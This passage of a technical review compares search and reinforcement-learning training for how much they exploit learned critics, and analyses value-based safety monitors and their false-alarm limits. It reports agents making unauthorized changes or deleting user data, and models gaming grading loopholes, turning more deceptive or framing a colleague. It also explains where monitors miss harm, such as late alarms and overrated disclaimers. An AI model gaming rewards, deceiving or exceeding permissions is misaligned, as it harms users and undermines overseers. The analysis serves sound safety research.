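Unlike a discarded draft of an essay, a discarded action may already have had effects, such as deleting a file. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), tree search for language model agents typically carries out candidate actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that most search methods assume the agent can return to an earlier state, an assumption that fails for sending emails, trading or giving medication.

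In a live system, even a perfect critic cannot prevent damage from an action if it scores the action only after the agent has tried it. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of causing lasting, unwanted damage. An agent that takes 20 actions has an 18% chance of causing such damage. If it tries three options at each step, it takes 60 actions and the chance rises to 45%.

Agents cause such damage even without search. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Agents can also do harm while recovering from a failure. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied 143 confirmed cases in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of them, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. About two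 thirds of these 30 recoveries repeated something already done, and the others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

Measurements of tree search itself mostly cover task success. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tested it on working copies of shopping, forum and software-development websites. Adding plain tree search to the agent lowered success from 54.8% to 51.6%, a loss of five tasks out of 155. The full system reached 60.0%. It postpones actions that look irreversible and, after taking one, never tries to return to an earlier page state. It also rehearses each return in a separate browser tab. Adding the handling of irreversible actions together with saved checkpoints left success at 51.6%, and most of the improvement came with a better rule for choosing the next action.

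Their system flags risky actions mainly by button type and label, and checks the network traffic afterwards. Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed stored data. The researchers didn't count how many of these changes were unwanted, and some tasks require them. The experiment therefore shows that search can interfere with itself on a website, but it doesn't measure how much harm search does to users.

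Simulating the candidate actions and carrying out only one avoids this kind of harm. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) does this for office software. The risk then comes from the simulator's errors, as in the robot experiments. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulator look up facts in the real environment through read-only queries. Going from one candidate to 16 raised average task success from 48% to 67% with this simulator, and from 13% to 23% with a simulator that predicted each result in a single step.

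The alternative is to undo discarded actions. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores local files and running programs from snapshots and reverses changes to online services with compensating actions, such as restoring old database values. Isolated copies of the agent's computer are not enough, because parallel attempts can still interfere through a shared email account or shopping cart, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note. Compensating actions work only if the service has a suitable way to reverse the change, and they cannot recall an email that someone has already read.

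## Whether search exploits a critic more than training does

A developer can use a learned critic to search at inference, or can train the language model on its scores with reinforcement learning. Both methods favour outputs that the critic overrates. Which one exploits the critic more depends on what "more" means:

- per nat: how soon true reward starts to fall as the outputs move away from the starting model's
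- per point of critic score: how far true reward lags behind a given rise in the score
- per unit of compute: how much exploitation a given amount of computation buys
- at the end point: how bad outputs get when optimization goes as far as it can in practice
- in lasting effect: whether the exploit spreads to other prompts and outlives the critic

### The 2022 experiments

Most later work builds on a comparison by Gao and colleagues. Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers against each critic, using either best-of-n (search) or PPO (training).

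They found that the true reward followed a simple curve for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's true reward set to zero, the fitted curves and their consequences are:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d = | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
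| Back to the starting level at | 4 times the peak's KL divergence | 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

The constants α and β differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means stronger overoptimization. Larger critics had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

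Best-of-n peaked and began to overoptimize at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, so search exploits the critic faster per nat. But Gao and colleagues conclude from the same result that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because training can increase it through changes unrelated to the score. If a model learns to open every answer with a phrase that it used to write 1% of the time, that habit alone adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, and the answers may be no better or worse.

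In theory, best-of-n and PPO should give similar results. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites a proof that best-of-n approaches the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. The large gap in the experiments therefore comes from how PPO changes a model in practice rather than from its objective.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against the critic's score. Early in training, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the critic's score than best-of-n did to reach the same true reward, so it was exploiting the critic slightly more. Later, it peaked at a higher true reward than best-of-n did.

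A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard in training, raised the critic's score at any given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. It made the true reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done. The researchers warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, one collection of prompts and mostly default PPO settings. They did not test beam search, so they do not show how training compares with step-by-step search, which can move outputs much further than best-of-n can.

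### Newer comparisons

Few studies have yet compared search and training directly on the same critic. In the closest successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, then either ran best-of-n or reweighted all the answers exponentially by score. The reweighting gives the distribution that ideal reinforcement learning would reach.

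With error-free labels, a single formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak true reward for both methods. The peak grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic. The two peaks therefore respond to more data in the same way, though they may not be equally high. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model on the critic's scores, so their experiment leaves out the wasteful changes that separated PPO from best-of-n in 2022.

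Their theory is useful for interpreting KL divergence. Suppose the true rewards of the starting model's outputs are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a steered distribution P that is K nats from the starting distribution Q, and any function f of the output,

E_P[f] ≤ K + log E_Q[exp(f)]

Setting f to t(R − μ), where R is the true reward and t is any positive number, limits the average gain to K/t + tσ²/2. With the best choice of t, this limit is σ√(2K). Replacing R with −R gives the same limit on the average loss. A system can therefore lose at most 2σ of true reward on average if it is 2 nats from its starting model, and at most 10σ if it is 50 nats away. KL divergence limits how much harm a method can do, though it doesn't measure how much it has done. Training usually moves further from the starting model than search does, so it has more room to do harm.

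A different kind of comparison comes from Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. In place of a separate critic, they used the log-probability that the starting model gives to an answer. They optimized this score by search, using beam search and a sampling method that favours likely answers, and also by reinforcement learning. On the easier mathematics problems, search consistently improved two 3-billion-parameter models. Reinforcement learning helped at first and then collapsed, even though its training reward kept rising. These are the percentages of MATH-500 problems that the trained Qwen2.5-3B model solved:

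| Training reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Log-probability, with answer length held fixed | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| Correct final answer | 66.8 | 66.9 |

The collapse came from the bias towards short answers that can also affect beam search. The model learned to write shorter and shorter answers. Holding length fixed during training removed most of the damage. Mittal and colleagues conclude that search had worked because it had too little compute to optimize the score fully.

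Weak optimization did not always protect search, though. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, both search methods did worse than ordinary sampling. Reinforcement learning on the same score did better than either search method if the researchers stopped it in time, but it did the most damage by the end of the run.

Poor results from training do not always mean that it has exploited the critic's errors, which complicates all such comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a critic that ranks every output correctly is always the best one for best-of-n, but not necessarily for reinforcement learning. The critic might rank answers perfectly but separate them by margins so small that the model learns very little from it during training.

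### What the same compute buys

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model grows only with the logarithm of n, so moving 20 nats away would take at least 1.3 billion candidates for every answer. Step-by-step search needs far less sampling. With four candidates at each of 20 steps, it could move the output by up to 12.7 nats, and best-of-n would need about 900,000 complete answers to move it that far.

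Search also repeats this computation for every user, whereas training does it once. If a training run generates 5 million answers, a system that uses best-of-100 will have generated as many after 50,000 requests. This comparison ignores the compute needed for scoring and for updating the weights. Search takes less compute than training to apply strong optimization to a single difficult question. For a widely used product, training takes much less compute per answer, but if the model has learned an exploit, every later answer can contain it without additional computation.

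### How training makes a rare exploit common

Best-of-n can return an exploit at most n times as often as the base model writes it, but training has no such fixed limit. Suppose the base model writes an exploit once in a million tries, and the exploit scores 1 point more than all other answers, which score the same. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1/β). The exploit then appears in about 2% of answers when β = 0.1 and in 99.8% when β = 0.05.

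Training can reinforce only what it samples, and a run that generates 100,000 answers has a 90% chance of never producing this exploit. But training can reach it gradually through milder versions. If a little padding scores slightly better, the model starts to pad its answers, heavier padding becomes common enough to sample, and training can then reinforce that too. Search with a fixed base model starts from the same odds on every prompt.

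This growth is common enough that researchers now try to forecast it. *SimHack* (2026) predicts the step in a coding run at which at least half of the sampled answers will exploit the grading program. It also used these predictions to identify training prompts that contributed disproportionately to the exploits. Acting on this information delayed the exploits in real runs and improved performance on the task.

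*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether training creates exploits or only fails to remove existing ones. In some settings, the answers whose reward had risen most clearly because of training were more likely than average to be exploits, which suggests that training was reinforcing them. When the reward for answering questions about charts depended only on format, reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

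*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested two related DeepSeek models outside training, giving the same tasks involving software tools to DeepSeek-V3 and to R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The survey treats the difference as suggestive, which seems right, since one pair of models cannot show whether the difference comes from exploiting rewards in training or from other changes, such as greater skill at solving problems.

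### Whether learned exploits spread

An exploit found by search affects one answer and leaves the base model unchanged. Training leaves the exploit in the weights, where it can affect prompts that the critic never scored. Replacing a faulty critic fixes a search system immediately, but a model trained with that critic must be trained further or restored from an earlier copy.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes studies in which exploits carried over to new tasks and evaluators. In some of these studies, models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating also showed broader misaligned behaviour. The extent of this varies a lot between models.

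*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they were substantially more deceptive than before on three tests of deception, except for o3-mini on the test of inventing facts. A developer who had run only the main test would have missed the change.

The UK government's AI Security Institute obtained similarly uneven results from four open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained the models on programming problems with loopholes in the grading. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them at most of the penalty strengths tried. In a second set of runs, the information about the loopholes came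 from synthetic documents instead of the prompt, and only the two Olmo models learned to exploit them.

Those Olmo runs had overall misalignment scores of 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase over comparison runs without loopholes came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65%. But one comparison run also drifted towards misalignment, and in a third set of runs the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the exploits appear consistently but wider misalignment does not.

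Most of these experiments involve loopholes in grading programs, and some of them trained models on written examples of cheating rather than on rewards, so they are weaker evidence about learned critics. A model that exploits a critic's bias toward long answers may just write long answers everywhere, which is a lasting effect but much less alarming than sabotage.

Search can also have some lasting effect without changing the weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that a language model can adapt to feedback that remains in its context. An agent that sees which of its earlier attempts scored well may write more like them, but the effect should end when the developer clears the agent's context and any stored notes.

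### Where search is more exposed

A search system usually keeps the same critic throughout its use. During training, developers can collect new labels on the model's latest outputs and train a new critic before the old one's errors do much damage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that the gap between the critic's score and the true reward narrowed over successive rounds, at a rate that depended on how the developers combined old and new preference data.

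Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of training a new critic each round. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the true reward ends up β · d · log k higher than with a single round. If the formula held exactly, four rounds would quadruple the peak true reward. The estimate assumes that each new critic is as accurate on the changed model as the first was on the original, and the researchers expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Developers could retrain a search critic in the same way, using labels on the outputs that the search selects.

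A developer can also test a trained model and decide not to release it, whereas a search system sends the answer it selects straight to the user. Tests before release help only if they include the search. If a base model writes an overrated harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a test of 1,000 ordinary answers has a 90% chance of finding none. If the test uses best-of-64 and the critic ranks the harmful answer first, that chance falls to 0.2%. An operator who later raises the number of candidates or changes the critic effectively has a new system to test.

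The clearest evidence that search can do worse than a trained model on the same critic comes from simulated robots. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started with MR.Q, a method that trains a controller to choose actions directly. They added a search that simulates three steps ahead and scores each plan by its predicted rewards plus the value estimate for the final state. Higher scores are better, and each set of tasks has its own scale:

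| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q: search using the lowest of ten value estimates | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search to MR.Q lowered its performance on 16 of the 17 Gym and DeepMind Control tasks that the researchers examined individually. TD-MPC2, another method with similarly accurate predictions, improved on 12 of the same tasks with the same search, so inaccurate simulation does not explain MR.Q's decline. The difference was that search made MR.Q's value estimates much too high.

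Chang and colleagues attribute the overestimates to a mismatch between search, which chose the robot's actions, and the value function, which learned to evaluate the trained controller's actions. The value function therefore had to score actions unlike those in its data, and it tended to overestimate their value. Taking the lowest of ten estimates largely corrected this. When the researchers kept that correction in training but averaged the estimates during search, the Gym score fell by 0.33, so part of the harm came from how search used the estimates.

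This is not a clean test of a frozen critic, because the value function kept training on data that search gathered. It also involves continuous movements rather than text. But a language model's critic can have a similar mismatch if it was trained on unsteered continuations and then scores prefixes that a search has selected.

Search can also fail without exploiting the critic. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which only one of ten actions leads forward at each step. Even with perfect value estimates, a set of 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of containing a successful one if the plans are three steps long, but only about a one in ten million chance if they are ten steps long. A poor result after a longer search therefore does not alone show that the critic was at fault.

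### Training and searching together

Many systems train a model on a critic and then search with the same critic, which compounds the exploitation. If training has multiplied each output's probability by exp(s/β), where s is the critic's score for that output, and search multiplies it by exp(λs), the combined factor is exp((1/β + λ)s), so the two strengths add. Suppose training has raised the probability of an overrated answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. Best-of-16 would then return that answer up to 28% of the time, compared with up to 0.16% for the original model.

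Training can also make later search less useful by narrowing the range of answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It proposes rewarding the model for the best answer in a group instead of the average one, so that training preserves the variety that search relies on.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, adapt training to a known search method. Their procedure has three steps:

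1. Calibrate. Replace each critic score with its percentile u among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, estimated from 100 samples.
2. Transform. Apply a function suited to the search. For best-of-4, they use exp(10u), which rewards the very best answers most.
3. Train. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on the transformed score, with a KL penalty.

The training procedure can also account for an attacker who asks the same question many times and keeps the worst answer. In that case it uses −exp(−10u), which concentrates training on making the worst answers less common. Compared with the best existing training methods, the procedure raised the win rate over the starting model by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries under best-of-4, and by up to 5% for harmlessness against the attacker.

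A larger reward model judged these results, and its labels matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The experiments show that training can prepare a model for search, but they do not show that the combination is safe when the critic is badly wrong. The transformation for best-of-4 could make a blind spot worse. Under exp(10u), moving from the 99th percentile to the 100th is worth as much as moving from the bottom to the 76th, so training concentrates on the answers whose scores are most likely to be inflated. The transformation for the attacker has the opposite weakness, because it largely ignores harmful answers that the critic scores highly.

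A developer can also train a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects. Balashankar and colleagues show that this is equivalent to using log u as the reward, where u is the fraction of the original model's answers that the critic scores lower. With a KL penalty of strength 1/(n − 1), the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by u^(n−1) and rescales, which gives exactly the best-of-n distribution. A single sample from this ideal model therefore exploits the critic as much as the best of n samples from the original model.

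The developer can then repeat the process. The best of 16 answers, each already the best of 16, is the best of 256. If the model imitates the selected answers perfectly, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-4,096, although no round compares more than 16 answers at a time. Training can therefore combine modest searches into the equivalent of a much larger one than would be practical to run at once.

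### Search run by an overseer

Some alignment researchers have argued that explicit search can be safer than the search inside reinforcement learning. Generating many options and taking the one with the highest estimated value works well, they argue, so any system that avoids doing this may lose to one that doesn't. If some search is unavoidable, it may be better for an overseer, either a person or a trusted model, to run it.

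Because an overseer knows the particular situation, it can consider few options when the critic seems unreliable and avoid proposing the kind of action that might trigger a known flaw. Reinforcement learning applies the same constraints to every situation, and its designers choose them in advance.

The argument holds only if an overseer exercises this judgement. An ordinary best-of-n program doesn't exercise it, because it draws the same number of answers for a recipe as for a question about explosives and returns whichever scores highest. An overseer may also share the critic's blind spots and so see no reason for caution. The argument gives a reason to prefer search that adapts to each case and stays open to inspection, but it doesn't show that search as developers usually run it is safer than training.

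### A verdict for each measure

| Measure | Which exploits the critic more | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Per nat of KL divergence | Best-of-n, compared with PPO | Clear in the 2022 experiments, but training spends many nats on changes unrelated to the score |
| Per point of critic score | About equal; training is slightly worse early on but reaches a higher peak of true reward | One study with older models |
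| Per unit of compute | Search for a single answer; training for a heavily used system | Mostly arithmetic, since no study has measured it directly |
| At the end point | Training, compared with best-of-n; uncertain for step-by-step search | Good for training's greater reach, but search did worse than a trained controller in the robot experiments |
| In lasting effect | Training | Strong for persistence in the weights, mixed for spread to wider misalignment |

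## When a falling value signals harm

A critic used only as a monitor estimates the value of each new prefix and raises an alarm when the estimate gets too low. An operator can then stop the output or send it for review. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains one such monitor to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. This quantity is close to one minus the true value. How much to trust such an alarm depends partly on a strict mathematical rule that the true value follows as the text grows.

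### Why the true value has no trend

While the base model writes without steering, the true value of the next prefix is on average equal to the value of the current one:

E[ V_t+1 | x, y_1:t ] = V_t

This follows from the definition of a prefix's value, which is the average reward over all its continuations. Grouping those continuations by their first token leaves the average unchanged. In the earlier three-token example, the prefix has a true value of 0.66. Token A lowers it by 0.06, B raises it by 0.24 and C lowers it by 0.36. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, these changes add up to zero.

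A sequence with this property is a martingale. The value can rise or fall, but its expected next value is never lower than its current one, because the current value already accounts for any foreseeable decline. At the last token the reward is known, so the value ends at exactly 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one.

### A limit on false alarms

Einbinder and colleagues use the martingale property to limit how often a safe output can trigger an alarm. Let p be the chance that an output ends safely, before the model has written anything. Einbinder and colleagues track

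S_t = (1 − V_t)/V_t · p/(1 − p)

By Bayes' rule, S_t is how many times more likely the text so far is among unsafe outputs than among safe ones. It starts at 1 because V starts at p. Each new token y multiplies it by P(y | unsafe)/P(y | safe), where both probabilities depend on the text so far. Among outputs that end safely, the average of this factor is

Σ P(y | safe) · P(y | unsafe)/P(y | safe) = Σ P(y | unsafe) = 1

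so S_t is a martingale too. (If some tokens occur only in unsafe outputs, the sum is below 1 and S_t tends to fall, which makes false alarms rarer still.)

Under Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching a level k. The proof stops the sequence when it first reaches k, or at the end of the output if it never does. The average at the stopping point is still 1, so the share of outputs that reach k, multiplied by k, cannot exceed 1. Stopping leaves the average unchanged if the sequence has a maximum length, and Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* that a language model's output does.

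V_t is below a threshold c exactly when S_t is above (1 − c)/c · p/(1 − p). Ville's inequality therefore gives

P(value ever falls below c | output ends safely) ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

Suppose 95% of outputs to a prompt are safe and the alarm fires when the value falls below 0.2. The alarm can then fire on at most 0.25 × 0.05/0.95, or about 1.3%, of safe outputs.

Counting outputs gives the same answer. Of 10,000 outputs, 500 are unsafe, and all 500 eventually trigger the alarm because their value ends at 0. When an alarm first fires, the chance of a safe ending is below 0.2, so on average at least 80% of alarms are correct. With 500 correct alarms, that allows at most 125 false ones, or 1.3% of the 9,500 safe outputs.

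For a mixture of prompts, the same formula holds with p as the overall share of safe outputs. These are the largest possible shares of safe outputs that trigger an alarm:

| Outputs that end safely | Alarm below 0.5 | Alarm below 0.2 | Alarm below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 84% | 19% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 5.3% |

### Why the warning can come late

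A falling value does not guarantee an early warning. If the base model writes a friendly answer and then, one time in 20, ends it with a slur, the true value stays at 0.95 until the slur appears. The drop is accurate but comes too late to prevent the slur. If the first sentence instead makes a harmful answer nearly certain, the value falls long before the dangerous details appear. Even with a perfect critic, the timing of the warning depends on when the base model's text makes harm likely.

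A higher threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. In the bleach answer, the value dipped to 0.4 and recovered, so an alarm set at 0.5 would have fired on a harmless answer, but one set at 0.2 would not.

Standard measures of accuracy can hide the difference between early and late alarms. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. They marked the token where each loop began and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to fire up to 256 tokens earlier. They set each probe's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger it.

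The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failing response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For probes on one model, Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer they read. But the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that fired only when a response hit the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, although it could never give a warning.

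The typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama, but after the loop had started on Mistral. Loops are easier to define than harm, and these probes learned to predict a loop's start, which differs slightly from estimating value. The results still show that a good detection score is a poor guide to when the alarm will come, and that a method that warns early on one model may fail to on another.

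### Level alarms and drop alarms

An alarm can respond to a low value or to a sudden drop. If each value is the exact probability that the output will end safely, the chance that an alarm is right depends only on the current value. After a fall from 0.98 to 0.68, the output still ends safely 68% of the time, so an alarm is usually false. An alarm that looks only for large drops would miss a decline from 0.95 to 0.10 in steps of about 0.02, even though the output would then have a 90% chance of ending unsafely.

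Drops in the estimated value are useful when the critic makes a constant error. Suppose it overrates every prefix on some topic by 0.3, and the true value falls from 0.65 to 0.15. The estimate then falls from 0.95 to 0.45, so an alarm for estimates below 0.2 does not trigger, but an alarm for drops of 0.4 or more does. A drop also shows a reviewer where in the text the problem began.

The size of a drop is easier to interpret in log-odds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show that when the reward is 0 or 1, each token changes the true value by

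log[V_t+1/(1 − V_t+1)] − log[V_t/(1 − V_t)] = log[P(token | success)/P(token | failure)]

A fall in the value from 0.99 to 0.90 multiplies the odds of harm by 11, while the same 0.09 drop from 0.55 to 0.46 multiplies them by only 1.4.

Some training methods make sudden drops harder to see. Einbinder and colleagues penalize the squared difference between the critic's log-odds at neighbouring tokens, which they say improves calibration. The penalty is 16 for a fall of 4 units in one step, but only 4 if the fall is spread evenly over four tokens, so training favours gradual declines over sudden ones. The researchers did not test how this affects alarms, but comparing values over a window of several tokens should recover part of the drop.

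### Calibrating an alarm on an estimate

The false-alarm limit applies to the true value, and an estimate can easily cause more false alarms than the limit allows. Suppose the true value stays at 0.95 for 400 tokens and the critic makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimate then falls below 0.2 at least once in 42% of such outputs, compared with the limit of 1.3%. Real errors at neighbouring tokens are usually similar, which lowers this rate. If the critic overestimates the value, detection is no longer guaranteed, because the estimate may not reach 0 when an output ends badly.

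Conformal calibration restores the limit on false alarms:

1. Collect n outputs that the base model wrote without steering and that ended safely.
2. Record the lowest value that the critic gave each one at any point.
3. Choose the highest threshold c for which at most (n + 1)α − 1 of these lowest values, rounded down, fall below c.

With 999 safe outputs and a target α of 5%, at most 49 can fall below the threshold. A new safe output then triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time on average, if it comes from the same distribution of prompts and the same base model. The proof uses only the ranks of the lowest values, so the guarantee holds for any critic, even an inaccurate one.

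For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover how many unsafe outputs the alarm catches. A critic that produced random numbers would pass calibration, and its alarm would catch about 5% of unsafe outputs. The guarantee also holds only on average across all prompts, so most false alarms could fall on one group, such as people with medical questions. It no longer applies if attackers start sending unfamiliar prompts.

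Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested calibrated level alarms on several tasks. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits, but detection varied with the critic. A critic trained to spot harm token by token caught nearly every unsafe output on FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges. Detection with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, never reached 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, alarms based on a process reward model caught over 90% of a Mistral model's wrong answers to mathematical problems, while alarms based on the Mistral model's own token probabilities caught about half.

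*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes a more elaborate approach that uses the whole history of scores. It trains a simple classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. This is the same kind of ratio as S_t, but calculated from scores instead of text, so it can respond to levels, drops and other patterns. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give the threshold directly. Because the ratio is an estimate, *E-valuator* also offers a threshold set on held-out runs.

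That precaution appears necessary, because when Schirmer and colleagues tried both versions on the Mistral solutions, the one that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit at targets of 5% and 10%, while the calibrated one did not. Sadhuka and colleagues report that their method detects more failures than a plain threshold, but Schirmer and colleagues found that it did better than the threshold on the provoked conversations and worse on FineHarm. The plain threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of a wrong mathematical solution. Part of that lead may come from differences in which outputs each method caught, since the average delay excludes the ones it missed.

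An operator who is more concerned about missing harm than about false alarms can calibrate on unsafe outputs instead. This limits misses but leaves false alarms uncontrolled, and there may be too few unsafe outputs to calibrate on. To be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of unsafe outputs, Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure needs at least 59 unsafe examples. If one output in a thousand is unsafe, the operator would have to label about 59,000 outputs to find that many.

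### Whether critics follow changes within an output

An alarm also requires a critic whose estimates move when the true value moves. The most direct evidence comes from the TPPO study, which examined the critics, or value models, that PPO trains alongside a language model. Wang and colleagues took eight solutions to each of 64 mathematics problems. At each of nine points in every solution, they had the model write 128 continuations and counted how many succeeded. They then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as this measured value from one point to the next.

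The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured chance of success about half the time, which is no better than a coin flip. Agreement was 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one attempt, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

During PPO, the language model keeps changing, so the critic has a moving target. Wang and colleagues removed this difficulty by training critics for a fixed model:

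| Critic | All measured changes | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | 52.7% | 53.9% |

The TPPO critic adds up a contribution from each token in log-odds, following the formula above, instead of estimating each prefix separately. It was reliably better than the standard critic but still close to chance, which counts against using drops in value as alarms. However, many of the changes were small, and the study covers only mathematics and gives no separate figure for the large drops that would trigger an alarm.

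Safety critics score much better on ordinary measures, but they can still misjudge many unsafe outputs. On HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues' critic separated safe from unsafe outputs with an AUROC of 0.95 in the first quarter of the response and 0.96 in the last, and its calibration hardly changed. An accurate critic should improve as it sees more of the response and be almost certain by the end. Yet this critic's average estimate over the last quarter still rated 31% of unsafe outputs as more likely safe than not. The figure was 24% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 41% on BeaverTails.

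One possible explanation is that the outcome is nearly settled in the first few words, when the model either refuses or complies. Another is that the critic's estimate depends mostly on the prompt. A critic that gave each prompt a fixed risk score and ignored the answer could reach a high AUROC, even though its estimate would never fall during the answer. Comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt would distinguish these explanations, but the published results pool all prompts.

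### One critic for steering and monitoring

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) proposes a learned value function that flags text heading for unavoidable harm, and builds its steering method on the same foundation. Using one critic for both detection and steering is a problem because steering removes the cases that the detector would have caught.

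In value-filtered decoding, an alarm that uses the same critic and threshold c as the filter can never fire on a token the filter has accepted. It can fire only on a fallback, when all 40 candidates score below c. On HH-RLHF, the fallback rate was 0.5% at the mildest setting and 9.5% at the setting that cut unsafe answers to 4%.

If the critic were exact and the filter never had to fall back, every finished output would be safe, because its final value could only be 0 or 1 and would have to be at least c. So if an unsafe output passes the filter without a fallback, the critic must have overrated it by its last token. The robot experiments had the same problem, and Khattar and colleagues note that no rule based on the critic's own predictions can remove unsafe choices that the critic misses.

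Suppose 100 of 1,000 unsteered outputs are unsafe, and an alarm based on the critic flags 90 of them. If a filter uses the same critic to replace those 90 with safe outputs, the alarm misses all 10 unsafe outputs that remain. The system is much safer, but the absence of an alarm is no longer evidence that a particular output is safe.

Einbinder and colleagues publish three examples in which the base model's answer was safe but the filtered answer was not. In each, the filtered answer gave a reassurance before the harmful content. One promised to help readers prevent manipulation, then listed manipulative tactics. The critic may overrate disclaimers, although three selected examples cannot establish that.

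Raising the threshold above c lets the alarm fire again, but the original limit on false alarms no longer applies, because the steered text does not follow the base model's probabilities. An operator can recalibrate the threshold on safe outputs from the steered system. That would control false alarms, but the alarm would probably detect unsafe outputs poorly, because those that remain have passed the same filter as the safe ones.

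### A second critic

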